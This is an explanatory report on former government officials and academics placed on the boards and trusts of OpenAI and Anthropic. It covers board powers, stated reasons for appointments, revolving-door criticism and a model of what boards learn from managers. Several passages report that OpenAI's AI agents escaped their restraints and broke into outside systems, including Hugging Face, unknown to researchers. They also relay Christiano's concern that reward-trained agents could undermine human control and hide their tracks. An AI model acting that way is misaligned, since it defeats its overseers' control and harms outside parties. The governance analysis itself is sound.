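# Former government officials and academics on AI company boards: what the appointments are for and what effect they have

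## What boards do, and who has been appointed to them

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have given former government officials and university researchers seats on their boards of directors or on a body that chooses their directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has appointed a former US Treasury secretary, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency (NSA), and two AI researchers. Appointees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, include a former White House official and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Most of these appointments came after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

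People who follow the industry disagree about what the appointments achieve. An outsider who understands a danger might delay a risky product, or make managers explain their decisions to someone they don't employ. Or the company might just gain a respected name and easier access to government. Much depends on the seat's powers, which vary widely among the jobs that news reports describe as "joining the board".

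### The powers of a board

Shareholders own a company and elect a board of directors to oversee its management. The board hires a chief executive to run the company, sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. It also approves budgets and long-term plans. Major transactions, such as a merger or a sale of the company, also need its approval. A nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has no shareholders, so its directors normally choose their own successors.

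A board can also delegate work to committees of its members. Most large companies have an audit committee that oversees the accounts. The OpenAI Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and can stop a model's release. Directors can demand information. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and can go to court if the managers refuse.

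Directors mainly influence who runs the company and the few decisions big enough to reach the board. They rarely run anything themselves. The full board of a big company typically meets fewer than ten times a year, most of its members have other jobs, and they work largely from papers that managers wrote. They don't choose a model's training data or read its test logs. Directors also have power only as a group. A single director can't give an engineer an order, and one who loses a vote can put an objection in the minutes or resign. Whether the board decides on the release of a new model depends on rules that each company has largely written for itself.

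Most former officials and academics on AI company boards are independent directors, as the companies like to stress. This means that they have no job at the company and no other tie that the applicable rules treat as compromising. Most outside executives who join boards are independent too, so we learn little from this status about what an official or a professor adds.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

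Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that the OpenAI Foundation controls, are both public benefit corporations. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors owe a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and a director who wanted to give up a large profit to benefit other people would have to explain how shareholders would eventually gain. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to make that choice. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, lists what the company's directors have to balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

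The duty is binding but hard to enforce. Under the Delaware statute, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. A non-shareholder harmed by a model has no claim on this ground. Directors also win if they made an informed, disinterested decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve, which is a low bar. Who the directors are therefore matters more, because the statute mostly gives them legal cover to argue for holding back a product on safety grounds and puts little pressure on them to do so.

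### Five kinds of seat

Directors vote on board decisions. A committee member is normally a director with an extra assignment, and has whatever authority the board gave the committee. A non-voting observer attends the meetings and sees the board papers, but can only try to persuade the directors.

Anthropic's trustees belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the company's directors and advises its leaders. They don't sit on the board. Anthropic says in one appointment announcement that the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and in another (Anthropic, 2026) that trustees hold no equity in it.

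A paid adviser has the weakest formal position, with a contract that the managers can end and no right to see company information. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, took paid advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity.

Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on making AI systems do what people intend, holds three positions at OpenAI. The headline of Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) could refer to either of OpenAI's two boards, but the OpenAI Foundation's statement specifies that he is a director of the Foundation, a member of its Safety and Security Committee, and a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group. He can therefore vote on the Foundation's board, which controls the company, but not on the Group's board, which directs its business. He also remains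 a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates advanced models, so he is not strictly a former official. He has agreed to stay out of all the center's model evaluations and any of its other work that concerns OpenAI.

### The appointments

The table lists the main appointments at OpenAI and Anthropic, along with some comparable directors at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The last column describes what was happening at the time of each appointment, which may not be why the person was chosen.

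| Date | Person | Earlier post | Body and seat | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| May 2021 | Will Hurd | Member of Congress; CIA officer | OpenAI board: director | No crisis or planned listing |
| Sept 2021 | Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University security think tank | OpenAI board: director | No crisis or planned listing |
| Nov 2023 | Lawrence Summers | Treasury secretary; president of Harvard | OpenAI board: director | Altman's dismissal and return |
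| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Head of the NSA and US Cyber Command | OpenAI board: director and safety committee member | Senior safety researchers left in May |
| Aug 2024 | Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning, Carnegie Mellon | OpenAI board: director and safety committee member; now Foundation director and Group observer | The same departures |
| 9 Sept 2026 | Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute | Foundation: director and safety committee member; Group: observer | AI agents broke into outside systems |
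| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | State Department and National Security Council staff; head of a security think tank | Trust: trustee | Launch of Claude models for security agencies |
| 21 Jan 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court justice; Stanford law professor | Trust: trustee, until August 2026 | Dispute with the White House |
| 13 Feb 2026 | Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff; finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Anthropic board: director | The same dispute; listing nine months away |
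| 9 July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | Chair of the Federal Reserve; Princeton economist | Trust: trustee | Confidential filing for a listing |
| 21 Oct 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and dean of science | Trust: trustee | Listing four weeks away |
| **Meta** | | | | |
| March 2020 | Robert Kimmitt | Deputy Treasury secretary | Meta (then Facebook) board: director | $5 billion privacy settlement with the government in 2019 |
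| April 2025 | Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser | Meta board: director | Federal antitrust trial about to open |
| **Alphabet** | | | | |
| April 2004 | John Hennessy | President of Stanford; computer scientist | Google board: director; Alphabet chair from 2018 | Listing four months away |
| June 2016 | Roger Ferguson | Vice chair of the Federal Reserve | Alphabet board: director | No crisis or planned listing |
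| Dec 2019 | Frances Arnold | Caltech chemical engineer | Alphabet board: director | Founders had just left executive posts |

Many of these people fit both categories, so counting officials and academics separately would require some arbitrary choices. Summers and Bernanke were professors before they held office, Cuéllar has moved between Stanford and public service, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense.

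OpenAI was recruiting former officials and academics well before its crisis. Hurd left in 2023 to run for president. Toner stayed and was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. She left as part of the deal that brought him back, which also put Summers on the board. Of these appointments, Summers's most clearly followed a governance crisis. Nakasone and Kolter joined within the next nine months, while the company was rebuilding its board and losing senior safety staff. Christiano joined after OpenAI's AI agents, according to Ammon News, had escaped their restraints and broken into outside computer systems without its researchers knowing. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

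Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Another early trustee was Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation and had worked in the White House, so the trust has included people with government experience from the start.

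Anthropic has had no boardroom crisis, but its appointments cluster in 2026, when the company was arguing with the government and preparing to sell shares to the public. The argument with the White House became public in October 2025, when David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, attacked an essay by one of Anthropic's founders as fearmongering, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Cuéllar became a trustee three months later (Anthropic, 2026), and Liddell became a director three weeks after that. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale. Bernanke joined in July and Stubbs in October. The shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after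 record IPO* (2026).

The timing of these appointments is weak evidence of their motives, because almost any appointment Anthropic made in 2026 would have fallen close to a dispute or a filing. Liddell had served in Donald Trump's first administration, which would be useful in a dispute with the second. He had also played a key part in taking General Motors public, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) leads with. Either reason would explain the date. The trust also had vacancies to fill, and Stubbs took one of two open seats (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026).

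Two people in the table later went to work for the company they had been overseeing. Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust in August 2026, after seven months, and became the company's first chief global affairs officer. At the time, Anthropic faced a Pentagon blacklist and fights over export controls, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026). Powell McCormick left Meta's board in December 2025 and became the company's president and vice chair the next month. Stubbs had a milder tie to Anthropic, which predated his appointment to its trust. Until October 2026 he advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and helped secure its access to models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

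Meta and Alphabet are useful comparisons because neither is a public benefit corporation or has a trust or foundation above it. Their founders hold shares with extra votes, which in practice let them decide who sits on the board, so a former official stays only as long as the founders want. Hennessy's appointment also shows that the practice of adding a distinguished academic to the board shortly before a listing predates the current AI companies.

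Officials and academics are a minority of the people OpenAI has brought in since the crisis. There are four of them, Summers, Nakasone, Kolter and Christiano, compared with at least seven people from business, finance or large foundations. Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, joined with Summers and chairs both boards. Sue Desmond-Hellmann of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman of Sony and Fidji Simo of Instacart joined in March 2024, and the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined in July 2026, while OpenAI was considering a listing as early as 2027.

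Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also vote on the OpenAI Group's board, according to Inside Philanthropy. The two bankers vote on both boards, but the two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano, vote only on the Foundation's. A decent argument for this is that people may judge safety better at some distance from those responsible for sales. It also means that neither researcher has a vote when the Group's board decides on a commercial plan.

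The division is sharper at Anthropic. Its board has seven seats, six of which were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). Two directors are the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, and a third, Yasmin Razavi, is an investor. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, whom Anthropic introduced as a physician-scientist, runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell is the only former official, though he spent much of his career in corporate finance, and none of the six is an academic. The seventh seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned. Three of the four trustees, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, are former officials or academics, and the fourth, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health charity. Except for Liddell, Anthropic's former officials and academics help to choose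 the directors but have no vote on the board's decisions.

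## What the companies say the appointments are for, and what critics suspect

A company usually announces a new director or trustee in a page or less, with a biography, praise from the chair or a founder, and a line from the appointee about the mission. Any company would praise its new director, so the more informative parts are the qualities it chooses to praise and the occasional commitment that an outsider could check.

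OpenAI and Anthropic have given reasons for these appointments that fall under four aims. The first is technical knowledge, enough to judge a safety claim without relying on the staff who made it. The second is experience running institutions in a crisis. The third is independence from management, meaning someone free to disagree with the chief executive. The fourth is standing with the public or the government, so that people who don't trust the company may trust the board member.

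### Seven announcements

OpenAI (2024) presented Nakasone as a cybersecurity appointment. It said it needed to protect the supercomputers that train its models, its customers' data, and its model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could copy. The company also hoped he would help it learn how AI could detect attacks on places like hospitals, schools and banks. Bret Taylor, the chair, praised his experience in "areas like cybersecurity" but did not mention management, though Nakasone had run two very large organizations.

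Kolter's appointment was even more narrowly technical. OpenAI (2024) cited his early methods for building AI models with guaranteed robustness and his team's 2023 work on automated ways to bypass language models' safeguards. It also disclosed that he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, and held a post at Bosch. So he had commercial interests as well as a university chair, and OpenAI didn't explain how it would handle any overlap.

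In 2024 the Safety and Security Committee that both men joined as outside experts could only make recommendations to OpenAI's full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive of the company they were meant to review. The committee has since gained the power to stop a release.

The OpenAI Foundation gave broader reasons for appointing Christiano. It cited his research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and his government service under two administrations. It also called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and argued that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. OpenAI had written nothing like that about Nakasone or Kolter.

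None of the four Anthropic appointees is an AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) stressed Liddell's 30 years in senior posts when it announced his appointment, and its president, Daniela Amodei, praised his record of helping organizations "when the stakes are highest". For Cuéllar, the company cited his background in law, governance and international affairs. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, said that it needed people who understood geopolitical competition, and that Cuéllar would be invaluable as governments adopted AI faster. Shah thus came close to saying that the appointment was meant to improve Anthropic's standing with governments, which are both its customers and its regulators. Cuéllar had also co-led the working group that advised California, Anthropic's home state, on policy for the most advanced models.

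Of the seven announcements, only Bernanke's bases the case for the appointee on a real crisis, the financial collapse of 2008. Anthropic expected him to advise on its economic research, and Shah praised his independence. The company supported that claim with its terms for trustees, who hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time.

The praise for Stubbs was about his character. Kahn reported that Amodei said Stubbs had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and Shah pointed to the large scientific projects Stubbs had led. The praise describes independence of mind, which isn't quite the same as independence from management, since someone who stood up to other physicists may or may not stand up to a founder.

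| Person | Technical knowledge | Running institutions | Independence | Standing | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakasone | Cybersecurity | NSA and Cyber Command | Not claimed | Military and public service | Security of OpenAI's systems, with no target set |
| Kolter | AI safety and robustness | University department | Not claimed | Academic reputation | Committee seat |
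| Christiano | Alignment; testing of models | Founded a research nonprofit | Claimed, as a critic of the industry | Work for two administrations | Recusal from some government work |
| Liddell | Not claimed | Corporate finance; White House | Not claimed | White House post | Board seat only |
| Cuéllar | Law and technology policy | Court, institute and think tank | No financial stake | Service under three presidents | Financial stake |
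| Bernanke | Economics | Federal Reserve in 2008 | No equity or profit share | Fed chair; Nobel Prize | Equity; help with economic research |
| Stubbs | Physics; use of AI in research | Large scientific projects | Independence of mind | Adviser to government | Equity, as for all trustees |

Only OpenAI cites knowledge of AI or computer security as a reason for an appointment. Nearly all the companies cite experience of running an organization, though mostly not in a crisis. They claim independence mainly for people at some distance from the business, such as Anthropic's trustees and Christiano, who has no vote on the OpenAI Group's board. Anthropic's announcement did not claim independence for Liddell, who votes on its board.

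Both companies have been fairly open about wanting people who know government, though neither gave access to officials as a reason. When Will Hurd joined, OpenAI (2021) wrote that its goal required "expertise in public policy as well as technology". Anthropic listed Fontaine's government posts when it introduced him in 2025.

Outsiders can test very little of this. The most concrete purpose was Nakasone's, protecting OpenAI's systems, and there is some evidence on how that has gone. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Christiano therefore thought OpenAI's security was poor more than two years after Nakasone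 arrived. Still, OpenAI had set no target, Nakasone doesn't run its security team, and nobody knows how much worse its security would have been without him.

The financial terms are easier to verify, but they only show a person's position on the day of the appointment, and that position can change. Cuéllar, for example, had no financial stake in Anthropic until he joined its management.

### Influence over regulators

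Critics suspect that AI companies appoint former officials and academics to influence regulators and to benefit from the appointees' reputations. Movement between government and the companies it oversees is known as the revolving door. A former official knows who makes decisions and which arguments persuade them. Current officials may also be more lenient with a company that could hire them later, even if the person it already hired never lobbies anyone. Economists have measured gains from political ties in other industries, so the suspicion is plausible.

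Most people can't assess OpenAI's safety testing, but they can see who is willing to be associated with the company. Appointing a respected person to the board may therefore reassure them even if the testing doesn't change.

Christiano's appointment drew the most direct accusations of influence-seeking because he kept his government advisory post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies, whose political donations were rising sharply, were recruiting from government and universities to shape regulation. It also reported that academics and policy experts worried about brain drain. If the companies hire the few people who can test a frontier model, the government has to regulate without them, regardless of anyone's motives.

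OpenAI replied in a footnote to its announcement, citing his recusal from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal from all evaluations matters because one that covered only OpenAI's own models would have let an OpenAI director help test Anthropic's or Google's unreleased models and learn a competitor's secrets.

A TechCrunch report carried by Ammon News predicted that the recusal would "hardly quell" concern about the industry's influence on policy. That seems right. The government's testing is largely hidden from the public, so outsiders can't easily see whether he keeps to the arrangement. It's also unclear whether a standard written for all developers counts as an OpenAI matter, though it would affect OpenAI too. The footnote covers only his work as a government adviser. OpenAI announced no matching rule for its board meetings, where he might hear the company discuss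 how to deal with the office he advises.

His other ties make it harder to describe him as a regulator captured by one company. He served on Anthropic's trust and, according to Financial News, once shared a home with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He also founded the nonprofit from which METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, later split off. In August 2026 METR published the first independent findings on how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Few people have this expertise, and it would be hard to find a qualified director with no ties to any of the others.

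Companies don't need to give away board seats to get access to government. OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's AI policy, to lead a new team, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported. Anthropic recruited Matt Clifford, who had chaired a British government research agency, and has Rishi Sunak as a paid adviser. This is some evidence against access being the main purpose of a board seat, but it doesn't rule access out, since a company can use several routes at once.

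### Christiano's reasons, and his critics in AI safety

Christiano wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk of losing control over AI if it "rises to the occasion", for instance by slowing development when necessary and sharing evidence about the dangers. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He argued that AI may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress enormously, and that developers now train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide their tracks.

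Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who share his fears. Under Christiano's statement on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, one commenter argued that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety field, and that working with OpenAI had led researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. The commenter took his joining as a commitment not to speak honestly about the companies, and had resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research center, partly over Christiano's influence there. The worry is that OpenAI will influence Christiano, and through him the people most likely to criticize it, which is nearly the reverse of the revolving-door complaint.

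Another commenter thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and argue from inside, even if they could then speak less freely in public, while others stayed fully independent. The two commenters disagree about how much a person can get done from inside and how much people outside lose when that person stops speaking out.

When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and he hadn't discussed this publicly. Some commenters thought this made him less likely to become a whistleblower. He confirmed that he had signed, disputed one description of what the agreement meant, and said that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still owned none. A commenter who had raised the concern found his explanation reasonable.

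Better evidence on whether Christiano would go quiet came two months later, on a podcast in November. He said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms right away because their security was too weak to prevent theft, Constantin reported. He thought fixing the security would take at least months. He now put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Although he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, he was publicly telling OpenAI to halt a central part of its research, which a director who had agreed to keep quiet in exchange for a seat wouldn't do.

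Even though Christiano is blunt, OpenAI could gain from having him on the board while ignoring what he says. A critic's name does more for a company's reputation than a supporter's, because critics are harder to win over. He seems aware of this, since he wrote in September that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his joining OpenAI's board would presumably not count as either.

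Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told Fortune (2025) that Kolter looked like a good choice to run OpenAI's safety committee. Calvin had little reason to be generous, since OpenAI had sent a subpoena to his home during its legal fight with Elon Musk. He was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but he warned that OpenAI's commitments could "just be the words on paper".

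### Surveillance, politics and famous names

Critics of Nakasone's appointment objected to his NSA background. The day after the announcement, Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, called it "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He wrote that there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director on its board*). He didn't name the reason, but given his history, he almost certainly meant surveillance. ChatGPT's users type in a great deal about their lives, which an intelligence agency would find valuable.

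Snowden offered no evidence that Nakasone would pass on users' data, and there is a strong ordinary explanation for the appointment, which is that OpenAI wanted his security expertise. The NSA defends American networks as well as spying on foreign ones, and few people know more than Nakasone about how hostile states steal from computer systems. But OpenAI's biography of him left room for suspicion. It described the agency's work as safeguarding digital infrastructure and advancing cyberdefense, without mentioning that the NSA also intercepts communications, and it didn't explain how OpenAI would keep users' data from the government.

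A third possible motive is repairing OpenAI's reputation, since Nakasone, a four-star general, was a reassuring person to have on its safety committee. ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board* noted that the committee had replaced a team that OpenAI disbanded after several of its leaders quit.

Critics suspect that Anthropic appointed Liddell for political reasons, because of its dispute with the White House. Liddell coordinated policy and helped oversee technology and regulation in Trump's first term, according to the Washington Examiner. Around the time it appointed him, Anthropic was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political advocacy group, so it was clearly putting effort into Washington. But it was also raising $30 billion from investors, and Liddell had been finance chief of three large companies, so it probably wanted both his political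 and his financial experience.

Bernanke's appointment fits the idea of borrowed reputation better than that of influence. He left the Federal Reserve in 2014, and the Fed doesn't regulate AI models. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) called him a rare institutional heavyweight for a governance structure that critics still question. A famous trustee can make the trust look stronger without adding to its powers. Fame may also give a trustee more real power, because his resignation would badly embarrass a company about to sell shares.

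Stubbs seems to have less distance from the industry than academics are supposed to bring. His help in getting Harvard access to Claude was one of several ties. The colleague who took over his AI advisory post had just spent a year on leave working with Anthropic, and another Harvard professor holds a technical job at OpenAI, according to The Harvard Crimson. When the newspaper asked Stubbs about his new role, he declined to comment and referred all questions to Anthropic. New appointees often do that, and it may mean nothing, but it's a little odd for a member of an independent oversight body to refer questions to the company he oversees.

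### Summers and the cost of a reputation

Lawrence Summers is the clearest case of a reputation becoming a liability. When he joined OpenAI's board in November 2023, Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’*, called him the surprise addition. He had great standing in Washington and opinions about AI's effect on jobs, but no technical background. He had also been a special adviser since 2011 to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, so his independence was open to question from the start.

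Two years later, US lawmakers released documents that included Summers's emails with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of the relationship. Two days later, on 19 November 2025, he resigned from OpenAI's board (Hutchinson, 2025, *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*). *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) describes his exit as part of a wider withdrawal from public roles. Harvard reopened its own investigation into his Epstein connections the same day (Kruesi and Ramer, 2025). OpenAI's board said it respected his decision and thanked him for his contributions and perspective, but did not specify what he had contributed.

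The emails had nothing to do with AI or with his work as a director. They hurt OpenAI because his reputation was part of what he brought to the board, and the company couldn't control what happened to it. The damage is hard to measure because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares whose price might have moved. A director from business with the same emails would probably have had to leave too, so the risk isn't limited to former officials and academics, but it is greater when a company appoints someone largely for their standing.

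### Why the announcements can't settle it

The stated reasons are good evidence of how each company wanted people to see an appointment, but they don't establish why the company made it. If Anthropic had appointed Liddell purely to improve its relations with the White House, it would hardly have said so, and it could have published the same announcement word for word. OpenAI could likewise have given the same reasons for appointing Christiano whether it wanted his judgment or his reputation. Critics can, however, quote the stated reasons back to the companies later. To learn the motives, we would need records such as the search brief and the list of candidates the company passed over. Even if the motive was sincere, the appointee may have had no effect. To show an effect, we would need to find a decision that came out differently because the person was there.

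## How a director could change a decision, and how one would know

To stop an unsafe release, a director has to receive a warning, understand it, be willing to object, and prevail. An appointment can fail at any of these steps, and strength at the others doesn't make up for it.

### From a warning to a delay

Directors mostly see what managers choose to show them. *What Do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, examines board minutes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Managers gave the board a single option on 99 percent of the issues. A board given one option can approve it, reject it or ask for more, but it may never learn what the managers left out. The boards asked for further information or an update on 8 percent of the issues.

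At OpenAI, senior staff and company leaders handle a warning about a new model before it reaches a director. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI says its leaders also brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. So directors who might disagree with a release hear about the model from the people who decided it was ready.

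A briefing can mislead even people who work at the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in 2026 that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. A director who visits a few times a year would have less chance of catching such an error than Murati, who worked there full time.

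Sometimes the managers don't know either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy nonprofits to hold OpenAI to its charitable commitments, reviewed the events before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. The campaigners couldn't tell whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. A committee with its own staff and direct access to researchers might have heard, but the campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help with oversight.

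A warning that reaches the board can still be hard to interpret. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, put it. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Customers pay for persistence, so a director skimming a long paper the night before a meeting could mistake a report of it for good news, though a professor of machine learning probably wouldn't. Economists have tested whether specialist directors do better in other industries, but time may matter as much as training, and everyone on OpenAI's committee serves part-time.

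A director who sees the problem still has to raise it with colleagues, when hundreds of people may have worked on the launch for months. The pay and the hope of another term can make that harder, especially if the chief executive has a say in who gets one. Economists have studied whether directors go easier on the executive who picked them. Professors and retired officials usually have a salary or pension elsewhere, which should make it easier for them to object. By contrast, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the two bankers on OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

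When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the OpenAI Group's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. This gives the directors some legal protection if such a decision hurts shareholders financially.

The director then has to win the decision, which normally takes a majority on a full board. The Safety and Security Committee looks stronger, since it can require OpenAI to halt a release without first persuading the Group's board. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee this power, or said which decisions it considers safety and security decisions. Managers could therefore win some arguments by saying that a decision isn't about safety or security.

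### Why a stricter board can know less

A director with the power to change a decision can be less likely to hear a warning. The economists Adams and Ferreira (2007) explain why in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, using a mathematical model of a chief executive and a board.

In the model, the chief executive knows things about the company that the board doesn't, and likes being in charge. The board advises and monitors the chief executive. Shareholders first decide how independent the board will be, and the chief executive then decides whether to share what they know. Sharing brings better advice, but it also helps the board judge when to overrule the chief executive, so an informed board monitors more closely. With a fairly friendly board, the advice is worth the risk of being overruled. That risk grows as the board gets more independent, and past some point the chief executive keeps quiet.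 The board can then overrule decisions it knows little about, and shareholders lose the benefit of its advice, so they may do better with a friendlier board.

Much of this applies to a board that can stop a product release. OpenAI's managers know far more about a new model than the directors do, and they generally want to launch it. A director who understood bad test results would be more likely to ask for a delay.

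The part of the model about advice fits AI developers less well. Managers in the model share information to get advice in return. An AI developer's engineers probably don't need a retired judge's opinion of a safety test, though they might well want Kolter's. If so, managers would tell a researcher on the board more than they tell other directors. But an expert can also use the same information more effectively to block a launch, so managers might be more careful around one. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

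The argument also depends on the board having few other sources of information. Directors of an AI company can talk to staff, read outside evaluators' reports or follow the news. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. Hiding the truth is risky when it is likely to come out anyway, because a board can dismiss a chief executive who misled it. OpenAI's board gave roughly that reason for dismissing Altman in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". But he quickly returned, so the episode can't have done much to discourage other chief executives from withholding information.

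Even where the mechanism holds, the case for a friendly board doesn't apply to safety. Adams and Ferreira asked what was best for shareholders, who benefit from good advice. The people a dangerous model might harm gain little from a board that is told everything but never objects.

One possible solution is to give the two jobs to different boards, as large German companies do. The paper compares that system with a single board. At OpenAI, the separation doesn't remove much of an executive's incentive to stay quiet, because the two boards overlap so much that confiding in the Group's directors as advisers also means telling most of the Foundation's directors.

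A later model in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius and Meng, 2010) adds two complications. First, chief executives can protect themselves by choosing complex projects, which widen the gap between what they know and what the board knows. An AI developer's main product is already too complex for most directors, so its chief executive hardly needs to do this on purpose. Second, powerful chief executives nominate the board themselves and sometimes want more intense monitoring than the shareholders do. A board that looks strict is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the chief executive has lost control of the appointments.

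### A worked example

Some invented figures illustrate how much each step matters. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, 10 of which should be delayed. A director hears about the problems with half of those 10, recognizes 60 percent of the problems they hear about, and successfully objects to 30 percent of those they recognize. The director therefore delays 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.9 releases.

| Invented case | Hears of | Recognizes | Objects and prevails | Releases rightly delayed |
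|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Better recognition | 50% | 90% | 30% | 1.35 |
| More power | 50% | 60% | 90% | 2.7 |
| More power, but managers share less | 20% | 60% | 90% | 1.08 |

Replacing this director with an expert who recognizes 90 percent of the problems raises the number of delayed releases to 1.35. Keeping the original director and raising their chance of prevailing to 90 percent raises it to 2.7. Even an expert who never missed a problem would get only 1.5 releases delayed if they still lost most of the arguments. Companies announce a director's expertise in detail and say much less about the powers of the seat, though on these figures the powers matter more. Expertise would matter more for a director who had real power but no technical knowledge.

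The last row shows the friendly-boards problem. If managers respond to a more powerful director by disclosing only a fifth of the problems, nearly all the gain disappears. If they disclose less than about a sixth, the company delays fewer dangerous releases than it did with a weak director.

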